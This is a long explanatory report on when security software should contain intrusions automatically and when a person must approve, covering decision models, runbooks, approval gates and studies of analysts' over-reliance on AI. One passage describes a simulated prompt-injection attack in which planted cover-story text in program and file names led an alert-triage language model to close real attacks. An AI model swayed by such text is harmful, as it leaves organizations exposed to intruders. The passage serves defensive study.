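Later work dealt with parts of both problems. *Using Specification-Based Intrusion Detection for Automated Response* (Balepin, Maltsev and colleagues, 2003) proposed suspending the attack first, then using a map of the system and an estimate of the harm each action would do to choose the best response. A brief suspension lowers *D* because the attacker makes little progress while a person or program decides what to do. Balepin and colleagues also allowed for uncertainty in that choice and built an early prototype.

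Papadaki and colleagues wanted the severity of the response to depend on the detector's confidence. If the detector is unsure whether a business-critical system is under attack, the software should start with a step that a legitimate user can easily pass, such as an extra identity check. Their prototype received its alerts from a console that simulated intrusions, so it demonstrated the mechanism but did not show that the responses would stop a real attacker.

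A milder action can have a much lower threshold. Suppose the payment server's software can block connections to unfamiliar addresses, which costs $5,000 if the alert is false and prevents $15,000 of the $20,000 in damage if the alert is real. The threshold for this action is 25%, compared with 91% for isolating the server. Software could apply the block immediately and ask a person whether to isolate the server.

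Stakhanova, Basu and Wong (2007) described a method that compares the cost of a response with the damage from an unattended intrusion, then preemptively deploys the most beneficial response. The method also adjusts its choices based on whether earlier responses succeeded, which helps correct wrong guesses if the organization has enough incidents to learn from.

All of these methods mainly address the response to one intrusion at one moment. But isolating a machine now may remove the need for a harsher step later, and waiting may reveal whether the alert is real. Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which each action affects the situation the decision-maker faces next, can account for these later effects. In *Model-Based Response Planning Strategies for Autonomic Intrusion Protection*, Iannucci and Abdelwahed (2019) found in simulations that long-term planning outperformed planning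 only the next step. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) applies the same mathematics to systems that are designed on the assumption that someone will eventually break in and that must then delay or frustrate the intruder in real time.

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, treated the question as one of timing. In an optimal stopping problem, someone watches a process and chooses the best moment to act, like an investor deciding when to sell a share. Here the defender uses alerts to update an estimate of the chance that an intrusion has begun, and at each time step either keeps watching or "stops". Stopping means taking a defensive action, which the defender can do only a limited number of times. The defender risks disrupting a healthy system by acting too early, or acting only after the intruder has done the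 damage.

Hammar and Stadler showed that the best strategies have the defender act when the estimated chance of an intrusion reaches a threshold, which can depend on how many actions remain. The simple formula also uses a threshold, but there the defender waits for a person's judgment, whereas in optimal stopping they wait for more alerts. An organization could wait for both, and cancel the approval request if new evidence pushes *p* over the threshold before anyone answers.

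The proof relies on the simplifying assumptions that the episode has a fixed maximum length, the system has a finite number of possible states, and what happens next depends only on the present state. Even with these assumptions, calculating the exact answer is impractical in most realistic cases. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2025) therefore includes an algorithm, T-SPSA, that learns good thresholds through repeated simulation. Hammar and Stadler drew the simulator's statistics from a digital twin, a working replica of an IT system, and then tested the learned strategies on the replica. T-SPSA did better than the leading alternatives in their setting.

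The 2021 work assumed a static attacker, one who does not adapt to the defense. Hammar and Stadler dropped that assumption in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023). They suggest that security products could use the resulting strategies to decide when to trigger an automatic response or alert a human operator, so the software would optimize the timing of both.

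People still have to judge how bad each outcome would be. Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, propose that users state their preferences about costs, benefits and risks in advance, and that the software act on those preferences when an attack is too fast for human approval. For example, a manager could decide, without time pressure, how bad it would be to lose the payment server for an hour.

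### A simulated comparison from 2026

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared human approval with automatic containment in a simulated network modelled on what Google has published about its own. The simulation covered two days and 73 attack cases. One policy sent every alert to a human. Under the other, a language model judged each alert first. If the model called the alert malicious with a stated confidence of at least 80%, the software isolated the machine or account at once. If the model called the alert benign, the software closed it. All other alerts went to a human.

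| | Human reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast and spared the analysts most of their work, but it contained barely half as many attacks. Canale attributes part of this shortfall to attacks that the language model labeled benign. The comparison therefore mixes two kinds of automation, since an organization can let software isolate machines immediately without also letting it close alerts. Sending the alerts labeled benign to a person would have preserved the chance of catching those attacks but required more reviews. The human times are also an assumption, because Canale drew them from a working-hours distribution instead of timing analysts.

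The software took 16 containment actions a day, two of which hit legitimate activity, such as an engineer working on an incident, so about 87% were correct. Under a stricter policy that required 95% confidence, it took 14 actions a day, of which an average of 1.3 were wrong and about 91% were correct. Both rates are far above the workstation's threshold of 2.4%. For the payment server with a perfect approver, the ordinary policy's rate is below the threshold and the stricter policy's rate is almost exactly at it.

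But these percentages would be worse in a real company, where attacks are rarer. The simulated network suffered about 36 attacks a day, which Canale acknowledges is far more than a real one would. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and legitimate activity stayed the same, the ordinary policy would take about one correct action a week and still make two mistakes a day. Its precision would be roughly 7%, which is still high enough for the workstation but far too low for the server.

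Canale also trained a smaller language model with rewards that implied a threshold for closing alerts. The model gained 1 point for closing a false positive, lost 1 for closing a real attack, and gained half a point for sending a real attack to a human. If the chance of an attack is *p*, closing the alert scores 1 − 2*p* on average and asking for review scores 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 40%. Few security managers would knowingly let software close an alert with a 39% chance of being a real attack.

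To correct this, Canale raised the penalty from 1 to 5, which lowers the break-even point to about 15%, and retrained the model twice. For types of attack the model had not seen in training, wrongful closures fell from 57% to 43% in one run and rose from 67% to 70% in the other. Unlike an explicit rule, a training reward apparently does not guarantee that the software follows the threshold.

### Unknown costs, shared mistakes and adaptive attackers

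Hardly anyone knows *C* and *D* to within a factor of two. Lee and colleagues warned that trying to put a number on every factor usually misleads, and recommended comparing relative sizes instead. *The Methodology for Evaluating Response Cost for Intrusion Response Systems*, by Strasburg, Stakhanova and colleagues, was meant to make the estimates more consistent by scoring each response on its running cost, how well it suits the intrusion, and its effect on the system. *Survivor* (2019), a system for keeping Linux-like services running during an intrusion, uses ratings such as "low" and "high" instead of monetary values, because its designers assume that accurate asset values and records of past intrusions are unavailable.

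Rough figures are often enough. With a precision of 9% and a *D* of $20,000, isolating at once pays as long as a wrongful isolation costs less than about $2,000. A company can therefore isolate an idle laptop at once whether a mistake would cost $300 or $900, while isolating the payment server should wait for a person whether a mistake would cost $100,000 or $400,000. Careful estimates are useful mainly for machines in between, such as a file server that one department uses heavily.

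A harder problem is that mistakes on different machines tend to happen together. Suppose a faulty detection rule flags a normal program on 1,000 workstations within a minute. Multiplying $500 by 1,000 gives a loss of $500,000, but a help desk that can reconnect one laptop in an hour can't reconnect a thousand that quickly, and whole departments stop work at once. Faulty security software has caused accidents like this. The alerts are also either nearly all real or nearly all false, so the organization is taking one large risk rather than the thousand small, separate risks in the formula.

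A sudden burst of alerts could equally come from a worm, in which case isolating everything immediately may be the right response. Looking at each machine separately won't distinguish the two. Hoang Hai Nguyen, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, instead planned containment for the whole network, combining noisy and sometimes conflicting reports and accounting for the harm done by decisions based on bad information. Nguyen illustrated the method on a small network, so it is unclear how well it would work on thousands of machines.

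The approver's mistakes are also correlated with the software's, because an approver who sees the same misleading evidence as the detector is likely to reach the same wrong conclusion. An approver who catches half of all false positives on average might therefore catch almost none of a thousand that all look alike.

Finally, attackers can distort the estimates of *D* and *p*. An intruder who knows that a server waits for approval can strike when nobody is likely to answer, so the average *D* from past incidents will be too low. Intruders can also make *p* look lower than it is. Canale had one language model play the attacker and write text into fields that real attackers control, such as the name of a program. The attacking model saw only the verdict of the model judging the alerts, and could try again. With eight attempts at each of 27 attacks that one of Google's cheaper models had correctly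 kept open, it got 56% of them closed.

The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a file name with a ticket number for a debugging session that the operations team had supposedly authorized. They worked less often on Gemini 4, but it still closed 17% of the attacks it had previously kept open. An attacker can also plant convincing signs of an intrusion on a healthy server so that the defender's own software takes it offline.

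## How do security teams decide which actions need approval?

Security teams write rules in advance that sort containment actions into levels of approval, because they rarely have time during an incident to decide which actions need it. Software takes some actions alone, an analyst must approve others, and a few need approval from a manager or the owner of the affected system.

*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, an example runbook (a document of response procedures) on a personal GitHub site, sets out such rules in detail. They apply to both SOAR playbooks and AI agents.

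| Action | Software acts alone if | A person must approve if | Automation may not act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | A high-confidence alert involves a file or address that Google's threat-intelligence service rates as malicious | The computer is in production use or of high value | Servers on a "do not isolate" list, such as domain controllers |
| Block an address | A critical alert involves a badly rated address, or a trusted source lists the address, or several computers are contacting it suspiciously | A business-critical service uses the address | Addresses on an allow list, or belonging to critical partners |
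| Disable an account | Several high-confidence alerts involve the account and its behavior is unusual | The account has administrator rights, or belongs to a listed executive | Critical service accounts, unless an override applies |

A service account is used by a program rather than a person. Actions on executives' accounts need approval from a senior analyst or management.

The runbook sends no decisions to a system's owner, but some need the owner's input. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), an article that the automation vendor Tines wrote and paid for, gives the example of a suspicious service account that supports payment processing. Disabling it might pause a background task or stop customers from buying anything. The analyst can't tell which from a risk score and may not know otherwise. Tines recommends that security staff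 and the service's owner agree beforehand on when software may act immediately.

### Confidence, importance, scale and reversibility

The runbook requires more evidence for more disruptive actions, which is consistent with the threshold formula. An address can be blocked if any one of three conditions is met, but isolating a computer requires both an alert and a bad rating. For a file, a bad rating is one above 10, which roughly means that more than ten security products flag it.

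Such ratings work well for malware that many people have seen. They might well have failed to flag the intrusion at QNET, where the attacker ran a legitimate Windows program, unless the address it contacted was already widely known to be malicious. Under these rules, an alert about the intrusion would probably have waited in the ordinary queue.

The runbook's treatment of important assets is more questionable. It requires approval for disabling administrators' accounts because wrongly disabling one does more harm. But an intruder using one can also do more harm while the team waits for approval. Suppose a wrongful disabling costs $2,000 in lost work, and a real intruder has a one-in-ten chance of using the wait to take over the network, at a cost of $1 million. The threshold is then 2,000 / 102,000, or about 2%, slightly lower than for the ordinary workstation. Requiring approval makes sense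 mainly if the organization has few administrators and needs them to fight the attack. The case for giving executives extra protection looks even weaker, since criminals have good reasons to want their accounts too.

A larger number of affected systems is also a reason both to act automatically and to require approval. If several computers contact the same suspicious address, that is evidence of an attack, and the runbook allows an automatic block on that basis. But the block also interrupts more people if the address turns out to be legitimate.

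To make actions reversible, the runbook lists a way to undo each one and requires the EDR software on a computer to be responding before isolation starts. After isolation, the playbook queries the EDR software and tries to connect to the computer from elsewhere to confirm that the isolation worked. If either check fails, an analyst takes over. Without these checks, an analyst might wrongly believe that a computer is isolated and move on to something else.

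Teams can also base the decision on how long an action lasts. NIST distinguishes between emergency workarounds that staff must remove within hours, temporary workarounds that can stay for two weeks, and permanent solutions. An organization could therefore let software isolate a computer for an hour but require a person to extend the isolation.

### Low-regret responses

The Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD) program at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory starts by considering how much harm a mistake would do. The program was sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, and its stated aim is to move people out of the response itself and into planning and approving responses. In *Low-Regret Response Actions* (2018), a slide presentation from the program, Watson and Hancock remind organizations distrustful of automation that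 they already let vendors' products act automatically every day. They think the useful question is when to automate an action, not which action to automate.

Security teams automate an action when it is "low-regret". *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) defines a low-regret action as one that is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations even if the intelligence behind it is wrong. For such an action, *C* in the threshold formula is close to zero, so the threshold is usually close to zero too, and how likely the alert is to be real hardly matters.

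Frick applies the idea to indicators of compromise, which are addresses, websites and files that someone has linked to attacks. Organizations receive these in such quantities that many don't even try to use them. His procedure has five steps:

1. Discard indicators that local rules identify as false positives.
2. Discard those that existing security tools already block.
3. Send an analyst any indicator that matches a list of resources the organization relies on.
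4. Search the organization's records for any past use of the remaining addresses and files, and automatically block those that nobody has ever used.
5. Run further checks on the rest, and send an analyst whatever is still doubtful.

In pilot work, up to 99% of the indicators that weren't false positives met the test in step 4. An address that nobody has used could still belong to a future supplier, so Frick recommends a workflow that lets staff easily undo a block.

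Frick's *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage* (2021) describes similar scoring for organizations that share indicators with many members. For example, a recently registered website is unlikely to be critical to anyone's business, so blocking it by mistake would probably do little harm. Frick argues against waiting for proof that an indicator is malicious, because attackers have often stopped using it by the time there is proof. But he counts an indicator as low-regret if a trusted analyst is confident that it is malicious, which blurs his definition because the analyst's confidence raises *p* but doesn't reduce the harm of a mistaken block.

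Johns Hopkins APL tested the approach for a year with state agencies in Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts and Texas, and with Maricopa County in Arizona. According to APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial*, the time to defend against a new threat fell from about three days to under three minutes. One state blocked 270,000 attacks from a single source on the day the source was first observed. APL also reports that in earlier pilots with critical-infrastructure companies, response times fell from 11 hours to 10 minutes, and some pre-approved responses took one second.

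The laboratory reported these figures about its own method. The 270,000 attacks are probably individual connection attempts, most of which might have failed anyway. The announcement also omits the number of legitimate connections the feed blocked, which is needed to judge whether regret was low. Frick reports, without giving figures, that reviewing the automation's performance and fixing its mistakes was more efficient than reviewing every indicator first.

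The bigger limitation is that low-regret blocking mainly stops attackers who haven't arrived yet. If an infected computer has already contacted an attacker's address, the organization's records show past use, so the address fails the test in step 4 and goes to slower checks. Isolating a computer that somebody is using is never low-regret in Frick's sense either, because it interrupts that person. The method still helps with these cases indirectly because, as Johns Hopkins APL points out, it leaves analysts more time for decisions that could disrupt operations.

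### Inside an approval gate

For the remaining actions, someone has to design the approval request. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* recommends that the request explain, in order, what the person is deciding, what evidence supports the action, which machine it affects, what the action will probably do, and what happens if the person refuses or does nothing. It also recommends recording who decided, when, and what the software then did.

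Elastic's example is an operations problem in which a server shows customers outdated prices. It is useful to compare with LimaCharlie's question about a password-stealing tool.

| Part of the gate | LimaCharlie | Elastic |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Isolate one computer | Clear stored prices on one server |
| Evidence in the message | Names of the computer and the program | Number of matching errors in the last 30 minutes, and a reference to a case file with an AI model's analysis |
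| Effect of the action | Not stated | Expected result, and confirmation that only one server is involved |
| Who answers | An analyst in a chat channel | Any authorized reviewer |
| Time limit | 10 minutes for the question | 30 minutes for the entire workflow |

An analyst can read LimaCharlie's message in seconds, but it omits most of what they would need. The analyst needs to know who ran procdump.exe and with what command to tell an intruder from an administrator, and has to look this up elsewhere before the ten minutes run out. The message also leaves out whether the computer is a spare laptop or a payment server. LimaCharlie presents the workflow as a tutorial, so a real team would presumably add these details.

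Elastic recommends placing the approval step immediately before the first action that increases the impact on a live system, so that the evidence is ready when someone has to decide. Splunk's *Building a SOAR playbook for user-initiated approval of automation* follows the same order, with passive steps first and then a yes-or-no prompt.

An approval step needs a time limit partly because evidence goes out of date. If an analyst approves a computer's isolation four hours late, a colleague may already have cleaned the computer and returned it to its user. The form in Elastic's example would wait indefinitely by default, so the whole workflow has a 30-minute limit. Elastic also warns that once several requests are waiting, reviewers need a list showing each one's age and severity, or the requests will go unnoticed.

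### When nobody answers

LimaCharlie's workflow treats an unanswered request as a refusal, so a real intruder may stay connected when everyone is busy or asleep. The playbook records when a refusal came from the timer, so a team can at least count how often requests time out.

The limit of one approval request per computer per hour increases the risk. Suppose the intruder runs the tool at 2:00 and nobody answers the request by 2:10. If the intruder runs it again at 2:15, the software logs another detection but doesn't send another request until 3:00. An analyst who returns at 2:20 will find no open request, only a computer with a monitoring tag.

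LimaCharlie's variant, which isolates the computer if a second group doesn't answer either, protects an unattended network from a real intruder, but it can take a healthy server offline when nobody is available to reconnect it. The variant may also encourage analysts to leave difficult cases to the timer.

Elastic's advice is "don't convert silence into approval", and Tines agrees that silence should not become "accidental permission". This is right for Elastic's example, where the worst result of waiting is that some customers keep having trouble at the checkout for a while. During an intrusion, however, waiting gives the intruder more time. Tines's word "accidental" also allows for silence to count as permission by deliberate choice. If a computer's owner agreed in advance to isolation after ten minutes of silence, the isolation is a pre-approved action with a short opportunity to object.

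The threshold formula works better than a single rule for every machine. When the timer expires, the alert is no more likely to be real, but the remaining wait may last until morning, so *D* is much larger. At a precision of 9%, the software should isolate the workstation, whose threshold was only 2.4% even for a short wait. It should leave the payment server connected, because that threshold is still about 29% even when the wait would cost $500,000. In both cases, the software should also phone someone.

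### Exempt lists and containment caps

An exempt list contains machines, accounts or addresses that automation may not act on without a person's approval. The example runbook has several, including one for servers such as domain controllers and another for business partners' addresses. These lists are simple and work even when the detector is completely wrong.

Lists of machines exempt from automatic isolation need constant upkeep. If nobody adds a new payment server to the list, software may isolate it on its first false positive. An old entry for a retired server can exempt any machine that later takes its name. Exempting a machine only makes sense if somebody will respond quickly to alerts about it, because the most important servers are also the ones intruders most want to reach.

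A containment cap limits how many machines or accounts automation may contain in a given time. If the cap is 20 workstations an hour and a faulty rule flags 1,000 healthy ones, the software isolates 20, at a cost of about $10,000, and needs a person's approval to isolate the rest. Without the cap, the loss would be at least $500,000. Neither the example runbook nor LimaCharlie's tutorial includes a cap. LimaCharlie's hourly limit restricts questions about each computer separately, so the same faulty rule would post 1,000 questions in the channel.

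A cap on how many machines the software can disconnect without approval would stop automation during a fast, widespread attack. A worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds, as SQL Slammer did, would spread from one machine to 20 in under 40 seconds. With a cap of 20, any machines infected after that would stay connected until someone approved disconnecting them. As a reasonable compromise, the software could urgently call a person when it reaches the cap and meanwhile apply a milder measure, such as blocking the type of connection that the suspected worm uses. Separate caps for office computers and servers would also help, because losing 20 servers could close the business for a day, while losing the same number of laptops is a nuisance.

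### Industrial plants and hospitals

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. Isolating one of these computers may do far more harm than interrupting an employee's work. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) notes, for example, that valves that close when a system fails may interfere with cooling. It also warns that losing communication could leave operators unable to see or control a process, or even cause a safety incident.

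NIST suggests, for example, that malware protection in operational technology (OT) should notify staff of a suspicious file instead of quarantining it. It also notes that shutting down and restarting a system, the normal software response to tampering, may not be feasible in a plant, and that staff should schedule such actions around operations. Some systems are too sensitive for any automation or lack the computing resources to run it.

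A plant doesn't have to exempt every computer from automated containment. NIST thinks that engineering workstations and maintenance laptops running ordinary versions of Windows can have automatically updated antivirus software, much as office computers do. But besides the control equipment, the exempt list should include any office server that the plant's machines need to keep working, because isolating that server could stop production.

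Preparing automatic or remote containment can also make sense in OT. Many sites, such as remote pumping stations, have no permanent staff, so an intruder may have hours before anyone arrives. For these sites, NIST recommends considering a design that limits the damage in the meantime, for example through remote shutdown or disconnection. Engineers can also choose in advance what equipment does in an emergency. After alerting the operator, it might do nothing further, shut the process down safely, or hold its last setting. The safest choice depends on the process, since holding a pump at its last speed could be harmless in one plant but flood a tank in another.

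Hospitals have similar reasons to exempt equipment that staff use to treat patients from automatic isolation. If software isolated the computer that displays heart monitors at a nurses' station, the bedside monitors might keep working, but a nurse at the station could miss an alarm. Isolating a billing computer doesn't pose this danger, so the security team can decide as usual by comparing the harm of isolating it with the harm of leaving it connected. For clinical machines, blocking specific connections or dividing the network into sections beforehand is probably better than relying on isolating whole computers during an attack.

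### Official guidance and pre-approved actions

Official guidance supports limited automation but lets each organization set most of the limits. NIST's incident-response guide gives three examples of containment that software might perform automatically: quarantining malicious software, moving a compromised computer to an isolated repair network, and stopping an infected container (a packaged program that runs separately from others). NIST also suggests authorizing outside companies to contain some incidents automatically, for example by letting an internet provider block a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a website.

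NIST notes that when people choose the action themselves, written criteria make the choice easier and faster. The criteria could combine the type of incident with the factors NIST suggests for ranking incidents, such as how critical the machine is. NIST doesn't rank these factors or set a level of confidence at which software should act, so an organization still has to write its own version of the runbook's table.

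The 2025 guidance on SOAR, which CISA's *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation* describes as joint work by CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies, gives more detail on who should make these choices. Security staff may identify which responses to automate, but the Australian Signals Directorate also lists engineers to design the automation, developers who know how it might affect the organization's own software, and lawyers or compliance specialists. An analyst working alone might not realize that isolating a particular server would break a contract.

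The agencies say SOAR is usually unsuitable for organizations without an experienced security team or an established SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs and raises alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate's version for executives recommends making sure the SIEM raises accurate alerts before adding a SOAR. The software needs at least several weeks to learn what normal activity looks like, and if an intruder is already inside during that period, the software may accept the intruder's activity as normal.

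This advice is sensible, but it creates a problem for a small water utility with no night shift. Such a utility suffers most from waiting for human approval and is least able to configure automation safely. It could pay an outside company to watch its network at night and authorize it to take a few agreed actions. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that outsiders know the network less well, so the agreement would have to name the systems the company may not touch.

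As a simpler measure, CISA's November 2026 alert advises organizations to identify the owners of their systems and designate people to perform "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. CISA wants a person to carry out the action, rather than software acting alone, but with permission already granted and knowing that the action works. This would remove much of the delay that Hutchins described, in which several departments discuss what to do while the intruder is still inside.

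A useful pre-approval has to be specific. If it reads "The SOC may isolate infected machines," an analyst can't tell whether that includes the server that controls the pumps. A better version would let the analyst on duty disconnect the office network from the pump controls for up to four hours if there are signs of an intruder on the office network, and then require a call to the plant manager. The team can test beforehand whether the pumps keep running without that connection. When the conditions are this precise, either a person or an automated playbook could often apply them.

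### How far teams have gone, and when to remove a gate

There are few good figures on how many security teams automate each type of action. Tines surveyed 70 security leaders and practitioners for the article on the payment account. Of those surveyed, 64% used AI to detect threats, but only 26% used it for containment, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account. Nine percent described their AI as heavily integrated and able to act on some decisions without a person.

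Tines sells automation software, so it has an interest in showing that customers want more of it, although it acknowledges that the figures describe only its respondents. The 26% amounts to about 18 people. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. The survey also covers only AI, so the 26% might leave out teams that isolate computers with an ordinary rule and include teams whose AI only recommends isolation. The gap between detection and containment is large enough to be believable, but the survey doesn't measure how many teams let software isolate a computer without human approval.

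Ninety-one percent of respondents planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. For many teams, this will mean removing approval gates they added as a precaution. Splunk recommends human approval especially for new SOAR systems, and says an approval prompt can be permanent or stay in place only until staff are confident in the playbook.

Elastic describes four stages: software first gathers evidence, then recommends an action, then acts with approval, and finally acts alone on one narrow type of incident. It warns against removing the approval step after only a handful of successes. Even a playbook whose proposed isolations were wrong 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right. Twenty correct proposals in a row are therefore ample evidence for automating workstation isolation, but they don't establish the 91% precision that the payment server requires. By the same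 standard, that would take at least 32 in a row, and future alerts would have to resemble past ones.

Elastic suggests measuring how often reviewers accept a proposal, how long they take, whether the action works, and how often somebody has to undo it. The acceptance rate is the hardest to interpret, because if analysts approved 98 of the last 100 proposed isolations, that could mean the playbook is very reliable or that the analysts have stopped checking.

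## Do the people who approve actions catch mistakes?

An approval step is useful when the software is wrong and the approver notices. The acceptance rate doesn't measure how often that happens, so analysts have to be tested on cases where the right answer is known. Researchers have run only a few such tests with security alerts, and people often caught only about half of the software's mistakes.

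### Alert load and false alarms

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 SOC workers and interviews with 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives, and 18 thought a person must take part in detecting attacks. The title comes from a lead analyst who estimated that 99% of his SOC's alarms were false, "but we still have to look at them".

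Most of these alarms were what analysts call benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches legitimate activity. One customer sold furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

An analyst can dismiss such an alarm only if they know the customer's business, and many don't. One interviewee said that analysts serving customers with classified systems may never see a diagram of the network they are protecting. Another said that analysts at outside security providers pass many doubtful alarms to the customer as a precaution. The interviewees came from a small group of mostly British security companies, so the study is better evidence of how alarms go wrong than of how often they do.

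*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested how false alarms affect people's judgment. Volunteers at a US university played junior analysts and judged 50 alarms about accounts that had signed in from two distant cities in too short a time for anyone to travel between them. In one group, 25 of the alarms were false, compared with 43 in the other.

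| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The drop from 80% to 33% is mostly due to the second group seeing more false alarms. The group averages imply that people wrongly escalated about 28% of false alarms in the first group and 23% in the second, so the second group was no worse at recognizing them. It did take 40% longer.

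The difference in real attacks caught was not statistically significant, but each person in the second group saw only seven real attacks, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also lasted less than an hour, too short to show how months of false alarms affect someone.

In a more realistic study from April 2026, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from that SOC. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. That is a problem for approval records, because a colleague who reviews the decision later can't learn much from a bad reason. The result may also mean that some analysts recognize familiar alarms by habit, which would help them less with a new kind of attack.

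### When the tool gives wrong advice

The closest thing to a test of approvers is a randomized trial from Microsoft. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 professional analysts to judge 25 emails each. Employees had reported all of the emails as suspicious, but most were harmless. One group of 56 analysts saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent and its reasons, while a control group of 52 saw neither. (The remaining 59 saw the emails in the agent's order of priority, without knowing that an agent had sorted them.)

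The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in every queue. One was a malicious email marked harmless, and the other was a harmless email marked malicious. Each came with a plausible but false explanation.

| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Analysts who reached the same answer | 88% | 82% |
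| "Harmless", correct | Analysts who reached the same answer | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Analysts who made the same mistake | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", wrong | Analysts who made the same mistake | 46% | 17% |

A wrong "harmless" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack. A wrong "malicious" verdict made little difference, and Bono concludes that analysts do not simply accept "malicious" verdicts. But each analyst saw only one email with a wrong "malicious" verdict, which is too little data to support that conclusion. The true effect could plausibly range from a 13-point improvement to a 25-point deterioration.

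Wrong "malicious" verdicts matter most for containment because they lead software to propose isolating a healthy computer. Analysts who saw one agreed with it 54% of the time. The agent may not have caused these errors, since the control group did almost as badly on the same emails, but approving containment would still have been a mistake. These analysts also rejected 12% of the correct "malicious" verdicts.

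Both rates happen to be close to the invented ones used earlier for the payment server. With these rates and the same $300,000 of further damage for each denied attack, the formula gives a threshold of about 62%, compared with 91% for a perfect approver. An analyst asked to take payments offline would presumably check more carefully than one judging an email, so the true threshold is probably between the two.

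Bono recommends that people not review "harmless" verdicts, because they mostly agree with them. Microsoft's product already closes emails with that verdict automatically, which accounts for most of the time it saves. But 54% of the analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict still caught the attack, which automatic closing would have missed. Automatic closing would also help attackers like those Canale simulated, who manipulated a model into closing alerts.

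Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, seems to be weaker among experts doing their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and all four had tested experts on realistic tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the odds of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task were about 60% lower for West Point cadets than for the general public. But Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task, and wrong advice still misled many of them.

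### How an approval becomes a formality

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents that run networks and other computer systems, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) list several reasons why human approval fails, including fatigue, misplaced trust, time pressure and unclear ownership. They also warn that repeated requests that give little information encourage people to approve them routinely.

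Suppose a playbook sends an analyst 40 similar isolation requests per shift, and 38 are correct. If checking who ran the program takes three minutes for each request, the analyst needs two hours to find the two mistakes. Approving all 40 without checking takes about a minute, and 95% of those approvals are correct.

Checking is even less attractive when a request comes with little evidence. Layman and Roden cite laboratory research in which operators who couldn't verify an alarm tended to obey all alarms or ignore all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. In a chat channel, approving or denying a request takes one click, but a well-founded denial usually requires an investigation first.

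Deadlines may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. They dropped a correct first judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate was similar under time pressure, but the mistakes were larger. Isolation is a yes-or-no decision, so it is unclear how well this result applies to an approval that expires in ten minutes.

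Analysts may also have little to gain from checking. In Bono's trial, they earned four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless one, because missing an attack does more harm. An analyst who accepted every verdict without opening any emails would have scored 35 out of 40. Judging by the percentages in the table, analysts who saw the verdicts averaged about 33 points and the control group about 29. As a tool improves, it becomes harder for an analyst who checks its verdicts to outscore one who always accepts them.

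Workplace incentives can make this worse. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards fast answers. Analysts can also blame the software if they approve a mistaken isolation, but not if they reject one that was needed. Approving is therefore safer for the analyst's career, even when rejecting would be safer for the company.

Nobody knows how quickly approvals become habitual. Bilal and colleagues drew on 185 sources for their survey, completed in May 2026 and updated to 28 August. They found no study mainly devoted to how people perform over a long period with a deployed language-model agent. In existing studies, staff judged, for example, whether an agent's diagnosis seemed correct or readable, but researchers did not measure fatigue, loss of skill or over-reliance during sustained use. An analyst who has worked for six months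 with an agent that is nearly always right may behave quite differently from one who has just started using it.

### Target, 2013

When software doesn't act alone, a person has to act on its alarms. In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment-card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the US retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) describes the alarms, based on press and expert accounts.

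Target's Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behavior on a server around 28 November. On 30 November, the attackers installed software to move stolen data out of the network, and a detection system from the security company FireEye raised an urgent alert about the same server. The attackers updated their software twice around midnight on 2 December, and FireEye's system raised another alert each time. Target learned of the theft on 12 December, when the Department of Justice contacted it.

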